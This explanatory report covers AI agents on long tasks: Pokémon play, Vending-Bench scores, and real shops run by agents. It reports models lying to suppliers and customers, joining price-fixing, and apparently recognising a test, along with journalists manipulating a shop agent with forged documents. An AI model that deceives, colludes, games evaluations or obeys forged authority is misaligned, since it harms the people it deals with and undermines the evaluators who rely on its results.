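qingze concluded from the reasoning logs that Fable 5 was following a memorised walkthrough and using its vision mainly to carry out each move. The model wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before the game gave it that item. It read Chinese place names on the screen but used the English ones in its notes. Later it recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team.

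As a check, qingze ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of *Crystal*, which the model seemed to remember less well. In 763 turns, including three fresh starts, it never crossed the first route outside the starting town, even though it understood how the ledges worked and tried the gaps methodically.

This is suggestive, but one game is a small sample, and the two games differ in more than how well the model knows them. *Crystal* has older, coarser graphics, and its first route may be harder to read. Fable 5 may also remember more detail than earlier Claude models, or be better at turning what it remembers into movement. qingze proposed testing it on a version of the game with a rearranged map, where the memorised route would lead the wrong way. A model's performance should drop sharply there if it relies on its memorised walkthrough, but only slightly if it mainly reads the screen.

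The *Crystal* run also makes Fable 5's leap look smaller. qingze compared the model's success with VideoGameBench, an earlier benchmark in which models play from raw screenshots in real time. The best model there completed 0.48% of the games overall, and scores on *Crystal* ranged from 0 to 0.9%. Fable 5 got about as far as those models on *Crystal*, the only Pokémon game in both comparisons, although its one badge in *FireRed* looks far better than their scores.

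### A shared benchmark

Karten and colleagues wanted to make such comparisons fair. In one part of their PokéAgent Challenge, which began as a competition in July 2025, agents battle each other. In the other, they play *Emerald* as quickly as possible up to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. The harness may give the agent its Pokémon's health and levels, but the benchmark doesn't provide the state of puzzles or moving obstacles. The game keeps running while the agent reasons, so slow reasoning makes the run longer, as it would for a person.

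The organisers ran five leading models in one harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, or 1.8 times as long as an average human player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Single runs of a whole game are weak evidence about which model is better, because the same model in the same harness can take three times as long from one run to the next on just a short stretch of the game.

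Models without a harness completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. With a harness, models completed as much of the route as human players did. Popular coding tools such as Claude Code were not enough. Agents that used these tools with the same models lost track of where they were in the game.

The competition results show how much the design of a harness matters:

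| Entry | Time to the first badge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Heatz | 40 minutes | Scripts written by a language model, then trained neural networks |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes | |
| Anthonys | 1 hour 29 minutes | Language model with map data and pathfinding |
| Deepest | 2 hours 4 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook and pathfinding |
| Organisers' best average | 2 hours 24 minutes | Gemini 3 Flash with sub-agents and pathfinding |

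Deepest used an older model than the organisers did and still beat their best average. Its pathfinder used only tiles that the agent had already seen, whereas Anthonys read the walkable tiles from the game's memory, so even here the entries had unequal help. Deepest needed 649 steps and Heatz 1,608, but Deepest took three times as long, so ranking the two teams by steps would reverse their order.

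Heatz's language model divided the route into small goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error. Only 6 of the 22 teams with valid entries reached the end, and the two fastest relied on this kind of specialised training. Specialised systems also led in the battles, where the organisers' strongest ones could compete with top human players.

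Skill in battles was only loosely related to ordinary test scores. Among 16 language models, the rank correlation between battle results and existing benchmarks averaged 0.45 in size and was at most 0.77 (1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order). Some models that did well on standard tests did very badly in battle. After a small mistake, weaker models often made a series of worse ones and lost games they could still have won. Tests made of separate questions can't reveal this problem, because an error in one question doesn't affect the next.

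Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that models needed a harness to make any progress. Three months later, Fable 5 needed a much smaller one, at least on a familiar game. It still had notes, and its run doesn't show how it would do on the *Emerald* route under the benchmark's rules.

### Other long games

Zou (2026) reports in *Lumine 2* that by December 2026 an agent of that name had completed the main stories of two modern blockbuster games, *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. The agent sees only the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse in real time. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, gives an average human time of 27.3 hours for *Cyberpunk 2077*. Unlike the models in the Pokémon streams, Lumine 2 doesn't pause the game to reason, so its time is reasonably comparable to the human average.

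*Lumine* (November 2025) described the first version of its agent as able to complete missions lasting hours. Its best result in games it had not trained on was completing the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*. About a year later, its successor finished stories four or five times as long.

But Lumine 2 was trained specifically to play games. Its developers trained a small open language model on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. The agent takes in an image and acts five times a second, and it runs on the same consumer graphics card as the game. Its success shows that training on gameplay can remove many failures at long games, as one would expect if they reflect an engineering gap. It doesn't show that models such as Claude or GPT could do the same without this training.

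The unseen games are the best test of whether the skill carries over. Lumine 2 finished the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, a *Cyberpunk 2077* expansion that was not in its training data. This transfer is fairly easy, since an expansion keeps the original's controls and much of its world. Faisal counts 14 unseen games among the 35 in the evaluation, and the agent made hours of progress in each. That is a weaker result than finishing them, and the developers published no success rates or retry counts, so how consistently the agent performs is unknown.

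Modern games also help the player. *Cyberpunk 2077* marks the next objective and draws a route to it on the map, while in *Red* the player has to remember what a character said in another town. A 24-hour story with markers may therefore require less planning than a Pokémon game of similar length. Lumine 2's memory holds only 24 seconds of recent images and a record of earlier events that covers several minutes. Zou reports that basic control is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures involve memory and learning from events during play, the same weaknesses that kept Claude searching Silph Co. for weeks.

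## A simulated vending business, run many times

Unlike the Pokémon streams, Vending-Bench repeats the same task several times for each model and averages the scores. Andon Labs, the AI testing company that Backlund and Petersson founded, published the first version in February 2025 and a harder one that November. By late September 2026, the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page listed 63 models. Quite often, a company's new model earned no more than the one before it.

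### How the first simulations went wrong

In the first version, each model got five runs. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the business couldn't pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. The simulation gave every product a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. Written as a formula, the core of the calculation is roughly

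sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 20%. The simulation then adjusted the result for the weekday, month, weather and product variety, and added random noise.

Backlund and Petersson found that failed runs usually began with a small mistake, when the model assumed that an order had arrived before it had. After placing an order, the model received an email with the expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it told its helper program to fill the machine. If the goods were due later that day, the helper reported that they weren't in storage. The model only had to wait and check again, but it concluded that something had gone badly wrong and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

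The models reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned to the FBI, whereas OpenAI's o3-mini started describing its actions in words instead of calling its tools, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, decided that a supplier had cheated it, although the goods had arrived just after it checked. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but about 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email and realised that its stock had arrived.

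The best models could also run the business well. In its best run, 3.5 Sonnet tracked its remaining stock and discovered that sales rose at weekends, which the human participant had missed. A weaker model did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a longer memory, and removing the daily fee didn't raise its sales. They suggested treating the benchmark as solved only once models earned a lot and their results varied little between runs.

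### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the $500 and the $2 fee, but each run now covers a simulated year in San Francisco and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, and the model has to negotiate lower prices even with honest ones. It also has to handle delivery problems, refund demands and reliable suppliers going out of business, but it gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs, and doesn't include unsold stock.

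These changes make it misleading to plot scores from both versions on one curve. The first version's score included stock as well as cash, and each run stopped after a fixed number of messages, so some models got through far more simulated days than others. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the new rules, adds that the context window grew from 30,000 to 69,000 tokens and that the business now pays $100 for every million tokens the model writes.

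Plotting both versions' results on one curve could badly understate progress, because the first version had honest suppliers, required no refunds and counted unsold goods toward the score. In that version, 3.5 Sonnet's runs lasted about 124 simulated days on average, and its net worth grew by $1,718. At that pace it would have gained about $5,100 in a year, close to what Gemini 3 Pro earned in the second version. A joint curve would therefore suggest that AI had barely improved in the 17 months between the two models.

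### The record holders

The table shows each model that raised the record on Vending-Bench 2, starting with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Release date | Average balance | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | $5,478 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
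| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | $16,484 | |

The last score comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that Google had announced the model almost two weeks before its general release.

Andon Labs doesn't say whether its ranges are standard deviations, which describe how much single runs vary, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average. Astra beat Opus 5 by $4,333. If the ranges are standard deviations, this lead is about four times its typical error and almost certainly real. If they are standard errors, it is only 1.8 times its typical error and could partly be luck. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by just $245, which is negligible either way, so the April record effectively stood until September.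 Carbon's $970 lead over Astra is smaller than Astra's range.

The ranges do show that total collapses have become rare among the best models. If four runs end with the same balance and a fifth ends with nothing, the standard deviation is 56% of the average and the standard error is 25%. None of the top ten models in September had a range above 19% of its average. A run that went badly could still be consistent with these ranges, but a run with no sales, like 3.5 Sonnet's, could not. The most striking failure of early 2025 had therefore disappeared, at least among the top models, which is better evidence of lasting progress than the higher averages.

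### What the better runs did differently

Andon Labs found that the best models tend to keep using their tools at the same rate all year, whereas the main models in the first version did noticeably less each day after about 120 days. The best models also tend to buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

One poor negotiation can cost a model over a third of its profit on a drink, even if it stocks the machine perfectly. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, an elasticity of −2 and a wholesale price of $1. Under the simple formula above, the most profitable price is $2, and the profit is $1 for each unit of base sales. If the model pays 40% more for the drink, or $1.40, the most profitable price rises to $2.20 and sales fall by 20%. The profit is then 0.8 × $0.80, or $0.64.

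An agent can do well in the simulation without high computing costs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, averaged $14,428. A simulated year cost $104 in fees to the model's developer with Sol, $810 with Astra and $476 with Claude Opus 5.5, which earned far less than the other two.

### Newer models that earned less

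The models improved less evenly than the table of record holders suggests, because the table omits every model that did not set a record. Comparing the two companies with the most results shows this unevenness.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2: $3,591 |
| February and March 2026 | Opus 4.6: $8,018; Sonnet 4.6: $7,204 | GPT-5.4: $6,144 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7: $10,937 | GPT-5.5: $7,524 |
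| May to August 2026 | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5: below Opus 4.7; Opus 5: $11,182 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1: $5,422; Opus 5.5: $9,235 | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515; GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: $9,628 | |

OpenAI's results rose with every numbered release. Anthropic's best results barely changed after April, and its newest model in November earned about $1,300 less than Opus 4.7 had in April.

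The individual setbacks seem to have different causes. Opus 4.8's balance jumped when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026). The charge for written tokens may have contributed to the lower balance at "Max", since longer reasoning directly reduces the balance. The effort setting doesn't explain Fable 5's result, because all its runs fell in roughly the same band, well below Opus 4.7, at every setting Andon Labs chose. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Fable 5 was in the top ten in September, when the tenth-place balance was $7,343.

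Fable 5.1 had the worst result for its release date. It earned slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro, which was more than nine months older. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but Opus 5's own range was larger than that, so the two models may be about equally good.

Fable 5.2 suspected that it was in a test. 新智元 reports, from posts by Andon Labs, that the model remembered the original paper and correctly recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier went out of business, it assumed the failure was staged, and it treated customer complaints as part of the test. This was partly right, since Andon Labs did build failing suppliers and refund demands into the simulation. Still, the model missed bulk prices by ordering in small quantities, bargained weakly, paid 40% more than it had to for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of things.

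Andon Labs thought that this caution explained only part of the poor result. Familiarity with the demand formula should have helped, since it lets a model work out good prices with fewer experiments. A published benchmark can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability, as a later model might use the formula to earn more than it could in an unfamiliar business. Testing Fable 5.2 again on, say, a flower stall with a different demand formula would show how much of its result came from recognising the test.

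Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth. Its balance would have put it sixth in late September, but by mid-November Carbon and at least five other models had also earned more, so good results were spreading well beyond the record holder.

### Profits from lying

Some high scorers cheated. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay. It also falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them. According to Claude World, a website about Claude, this got it a 40% discount. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those amounts.

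In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Andon Labs may have encouraged ruthlessness, because it threatened less profitable agents with shutdown in the prompt for at least one Arena test, according to *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company.

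A balance therefore measures both business skill and willingness to deceive. The 40% discount would have counted as excellent purchasing. But dishonesty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra earned more than any earlier model without ever lying, while Fable 5 lied to suppliers and did poorly. Price-fixing can't have raised the balances in the tables, because models run those simulated years alone. It is unknown how much deception added to any particular solo score. Measuring that would require repeating the run with a simulation that checks the model's claims and ignores false ones.

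*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. A model that buys badly but restocks perfectly may end the year with the same balance as one that does the opposite. The dollars are also simulated. In December 2026, every business shown on the page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents try to make real money, was losing money.

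### What the record line hides

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record holders' scores and finds that the best balance rises by $822 a month. The line accounts for 95% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.95). Much of this regularity comes from including only record holders, because a record can't fall and a series that only goes up will usually fit a rising line quite well. Fable 5.1 didn't set a record, so it could have earned nothing without changing the slope or the R².

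When six weaker models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2) are added to the six record holders above, a straight line through the results rises by about $680 a month. Its R² is only about 0.5, meaning that release dates account for roughly half of the variation. Even this sample overstates how well models do, because weak results get less publicity.

The slope also depends on which companies' models are included. Andon Labs finds a slope of $1,047 a month for the best Chinese models and $929 a month for the best Grok models. The Grok series rose from $35 to $10,537 in three releases after Grok 4.3. Luck also slightly inflates the records, because the highest of many noisy averages tends to belong to a model whose runs went unusually well.

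The line shows how much the best available model can earn, which is useful to someone who can choose any model. It doesn't predict what the next model from a given company will earn, and Anthropic's results since April show how different the two can be.

### The $63,000 that nobody earned

There is no natural maximum score, so Andon Labs estimated what a good strategy could earn. It arrived at $206 a day for 302 days:

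206 × 302 = $62,212

With the initial $500, this comes to about $63,000. The remaining two months or so presumably allow for finding suppliers and learning what sells.

Epoch AI describes the figure as what "a strong human strategy" could reach and concludes that even the top models achieve a small fraction of skilled-human performance. That wording makes an assumption sound like a measurement, because no human has a measured score on Vending-Bench 2. The one person who tried the first version gained $344 in 67 simulated days, or about $5 a day. The estimate assumes roughly forty times that rate, while GPT-6 Astra gained about $41 a day. The person was a beginner playing under different rules, and an expert would surely do much better, but nobody knows by how much.

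If $63,000 is the human reference, the share of the gap a model has closed depends on the starting score. Gemini 3 Pro's balance is the natural starting score for measuring progress since the benchmark came out. Using the initial $500 instead measures the share of the possible profit that a model earned.

| Model | Share closed since Gemini 3 Pro | Share closed from $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 0.08 |
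| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The record tripled in a year, but by either measure most of the gap remained. However, if a good strategy earns $103 a day instead of $206, Astra's share from $500 doubles to 0.48, so the human reference affects these shares more than a year of new models does.

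### Thirteen months or almost five years

How long the rest of the gap will take depends mainly on whether the record keeps rising by the same amount each month or by the same percentage. Starting from Astra's $15,515 in September 2026, Andon Labs' straight line gives

(63,000 − 15,515) / 822 ≈ 58 months

and reaches the estimate in mid-2031. Alternatively, the record grew by a factor of 2.83 in the 9.5 months between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra, which is about 11.6% a month. At that rate the time needed is

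ln(63,000 / 15,515) / ln(1.116) ≈ 13 months

so a model would reach $63,000 around the end of September 2027.

The five records from Gemini 3 Pro to Astra fit a straight line (R² of 0.90) about as well as a constant growth rate (R² of 0.91, fitted to the logarithms of the balances). With five points and such wide ranges, the difference isn't meaningful.

The nature of the task doesn't settle the question either. A single machine has a limited number of customers, and suppliers won't cut their prices forever, so percentage growth should eventually slow. But the estimate of $206 a day suggests that point is still far off, and a model that learned to choose more profitable products could improve sharply, as Astra did. Progress could also follow neither pattern, rising quickly for a while and then levelling off below $63,000 if the estimate is too high.

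A straight line from Astra reaches about $17,350 by 10 November, Gemini 4 Carbon's release date, and constant growth reaches about $19,800. Carbon's $16,484 is below both and closer to the line. This is weak evidence for the straight line, the slower path, because Carbon's shortfall from it is smaller than Astra's own range, and both forecasts start from a record that may have been partly lucky. By March 2027, the line reaches about $20,400 and constant growth about $30,000, a difference several times larger than the ranges Andon Labs has reported so far.

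## Real shops run by AI agents

In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned $500 into an average of $7,204 over a simulated year. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, an agent using the same model took charge of a gift shop in San Francisco in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. By September, $60,000 remained. Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of office vending machines and a café. According to the operators, only one of these businesses regularly made money, a small shop in Anthropic's offices.

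All of this evidence comes from field reports. Nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager for comparison, and the operators often changed the model, tools and instructions at about the same time. The reports also give sales more often than profit.

| Business | Opened | Model | Sales | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, phase one | Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No total | A loss, shown only in a chart |
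| Anthropic's office shop, phase two | During 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | No total | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025, shown only in a chart |
| Andon Labs' vending machines | By August 2025 | Six models | Over $14,000 | No meaningful profit, no figure |
| Newsroom kiosk | November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4.5 | No total | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No total | No figure; cash down $40,000 by September |
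| Andon Café, Stockholm | 18 April 2026 | Gemini, version not given | Over $5,700 by early May | No profit by November, no figure |

### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, posed as its wholesaler. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss and kept giving discounts to people who asked. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money but gave no dollar total.

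Later that year the shop did much better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic again gave no dollar total, and it didn't say whether the profits accounted for the cost of running Claude or the time people spent stocking the machines. In one message to another agent, an agent reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and got the remaining amount wrong by $63.55.

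Several changes addressed the errors that had lost money. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. When somebody asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying, which led to higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic considers this requirement one of the most helpful changes.

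Supervision by another AI helped less. Anthropic made an agent named Seymour Cash chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic was happier with Clothius, an agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise. Clothius even made a profit on some metal cubes, and doing so became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

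The timing is some evidence of which changes mattered. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), from late August, describes a deployment, probably Anthropic's, that already had a chief executive and two other agents. Several of the report's examples come from Sonnet 4. None of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit by then, so moving from 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 and adding a chief executive had not been enough. Sonnet 4.5 came out a month later. Anthropic also kept changing the tools and prompts, and it reported no trial of the old model with the new tools, which would have separated the effect of the model from that of the tools.

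The tools and procedures probably account for much of the improvement, because a model given the purchase price of a cube needs little extra judgement to avoid selling it for less. After phase one, Anthropic itself blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and weak prompts. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits with any model.

### Journalists against the kiosk

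In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions of Claudius over three weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the kiosk and logged its contents, wrote an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

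The original version of Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, enforced its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, though the newsroom later returned it. By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red.

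After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. For a while the new version refused price cuts and special requests. Then a journalist produced a forged company document and fake minutes of a meeting at which the board suspended Cash's authority. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again.

This was the closest thing to a direct comparison, because both versions served largely the same customers in the same place. The newer version was at a slight disadvantage, since the journalists had already had a week of practice. Stern doesn't report each version's losses separately, so Sonnet 4.5 may have lost less. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said that earlier models would have done far worse. The kiosk results offer little support for this, since both versions ended up giving away the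 stock.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. Graham added that the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. Either might explain part of the failure. But Anthropic also suspected that many of the shop's problems came from training Claude to be helpful, and a larger context window wouldn't fix that. Few shops have 70 journalists trying to trick them, but one determined customer was enough to trick Claudius in the newsroom.

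### Seven machines and $14,000 in sales

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The machines' sales totaled just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. Andon Labs stressed that these were "not profits" and gave no figure for profit or loss.

Andon Labs staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee, and they regularly corrected the agents. Without this help, the financial results could have been far worse. During one promotion, a Sonnet 4 agent agreed to sell everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and accepted orders that would have cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 in revenue. It cancelled the orders after somebody questioned the promotion and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. The profit of a business like this therefore depends partly on how quickly people notice the agent's mistakes.

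The vending machine at Anthropic was still running in 2026, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* mentions others at OpenAI and xAI. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's operations as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). That was not true of the vending machines in August 2025, when Andon Labs staff still regularly corrected the agents.

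### Luna's gift shop

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, opened in April 2026 on a three-year lease. The agent Luna chose the concept, stock and prices, and interviewed and hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs two full-time workers there, with guaranteed pay. Luna told Sherwood News that it has a board of advisers at Andon Labs.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that, soon after the store opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon in September. The founders were right about the profit, as the store's revenue was far below even the cost of running the AI.

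The cash balance had fallen by $40,000 in five months, or about $8,000 a month. The shop's actual loss could be different, because some of the money bought stock and furnishings that the shop still has, and the balance may leave out some costs. Two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would have cost roughly $33,000 over the same period, before any rent.

The workers also do some of the managing. Felix, the store lead, told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. Luna, the AI manager, repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He sometimes ignored instructions that would have left the shop floor unattended. Still, he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

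Luna's memory was less dependable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it.

The shop is also a weak test of whether an agent can make money, because profit isn't its only purpose. Felix told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Barmann saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs (*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, 2026).

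### Mona's café

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits and hired two baristas, who make the coffee and serve customers.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of over $4,000 in the first fourteen days. Mona also made two one-off deals, selling 300 free-coffee codes for $952 and the name of a pastry for $317. If the revenue figure includes these deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

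The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) soon reported sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000. The café had therefore spent roughly $22,000. Mona's first task list included a $13,000 deposit, which would normally be refunded later. If it came out of the same budget, it accounts for more than half of the spending. These figures were too early to show that Mona was driving the café out of business, which was Landymore's (2026) judgment in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

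By November, the café was getting fewer than 10 purchases on most days, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings. Cheaper AI wouldn't make the café profitable, because even at $10 each, nine purchases bring in $90, which is less than a barista earns in a day.

In spring, Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day. Many came out of curiosity, so the novelty probably wore off. Luna had warned in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from its first two weeks, that novelty brings people in only once.

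Mona also ordered badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and, on some days, too much bread. On other days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, saying that Mona forgot its past orders once they dropped out of it. An easily searchable record of purchases might fix that, but it wouldn't have stopped Mona from ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of the egg order. When the staff pointed out that they had no stove, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

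### How fast the shops improved

Anthropic's shop lost money steadily in spring 2025 but had mostly profitable weeks by December, so it took about nine months to first succeed. The conditions were favourable, with customers in the same building, free or nearly free labour, and people who stepped in when things went wrong. The newer version failed under pressure from journalists within the same nine months. Nobody can calculate how much of the gap to human performance the shop closed, because it has no published dollar totals and no human baseline.

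The San Francisco shop and the café provide even less evidence about how fast agents improved. Neither made a profit in its first months, but new shops with human managers often don't either. Reports from later in the year don't say which version of Claude or Gemini ran them, so a lack of progress might be due to an old model. A drop in curious visitors could also hide better management. Vending-Bench avoids this problem because it simulates customers with a formula. In a real shop, an agent that negotiates well and never runs out of stock can still lose money because few people want what it sells.

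The operators also have a stake in the results. *Andon Labs* describes the company's aim as running organisations "without humans in the loop", and in September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run other people's businesses. Anthropic sells the model behind Claudius. Both companies have published detailed accounts of embarrassing failures, so they aren't simply hiding bad news, but funny failures also bring publicity. Visits by reporters provide an independent check on customers and cash, though reporters may also favour unusual failures, such as exploding eggs, over routine successes, such as correct bread orders.

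Counting the errors that an agent controls would measure its improvement better than profit would. Operators could record how often it sells below cost, orders something useless or needs a person to intervene. To compare models, they could alternate an old and a new one weekly in the same shop. One of the café's baristas told the news agency AFP that he had already built a "wall of shame" for Mona's unnecessary purchases, including 10 litres of cooking oil (*Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, AFP report carried by Nova News).

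## Grid puzzles and unfamiliar games with private test sets

The reports from real shops have no human baseline and few fair comparisons between models. ARC Prize has tested people on its ARC-AGI tests, and it compares models fairly by giving them all the same questions and keeping the scored ones private. By November 2026, the best score on each of the three tests was above 95%. The best score on the newest test had been below 1% in April.

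### One puzzle, worked through

Grids in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. This invented puzzle works the same way with a single row of six cells.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | red, black, black, grey, black, black | red, red, red, grey, black, black |
| Second example | blue, black, grey, black, black, black | blue, blue, grey, black, black, black |
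| Third example | black, green, black, black, black, grey | black, green, green, green, green, grey |
| Question | black, black, yellow, black, grey, black | ? |

The rule is that a colour spreads to the right until it hits grey. The first example also fits other rules. The colour could fill the next two cells, but in the second example it fills only one more. Everything to the left of the grey cell could turn red, but in the third example the cell to the left of the green one stays black. The answer is black, black, yellow, yellow, grey, black, and it counts only if every cell is right.

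Solving this puzzle takes no knowledge beyond simple ideas such as objects and barriers. Each real puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 combine several rules or give shapes a symbolic meaning. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first test and about 300 seconds in the second, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

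### What private questions rule out

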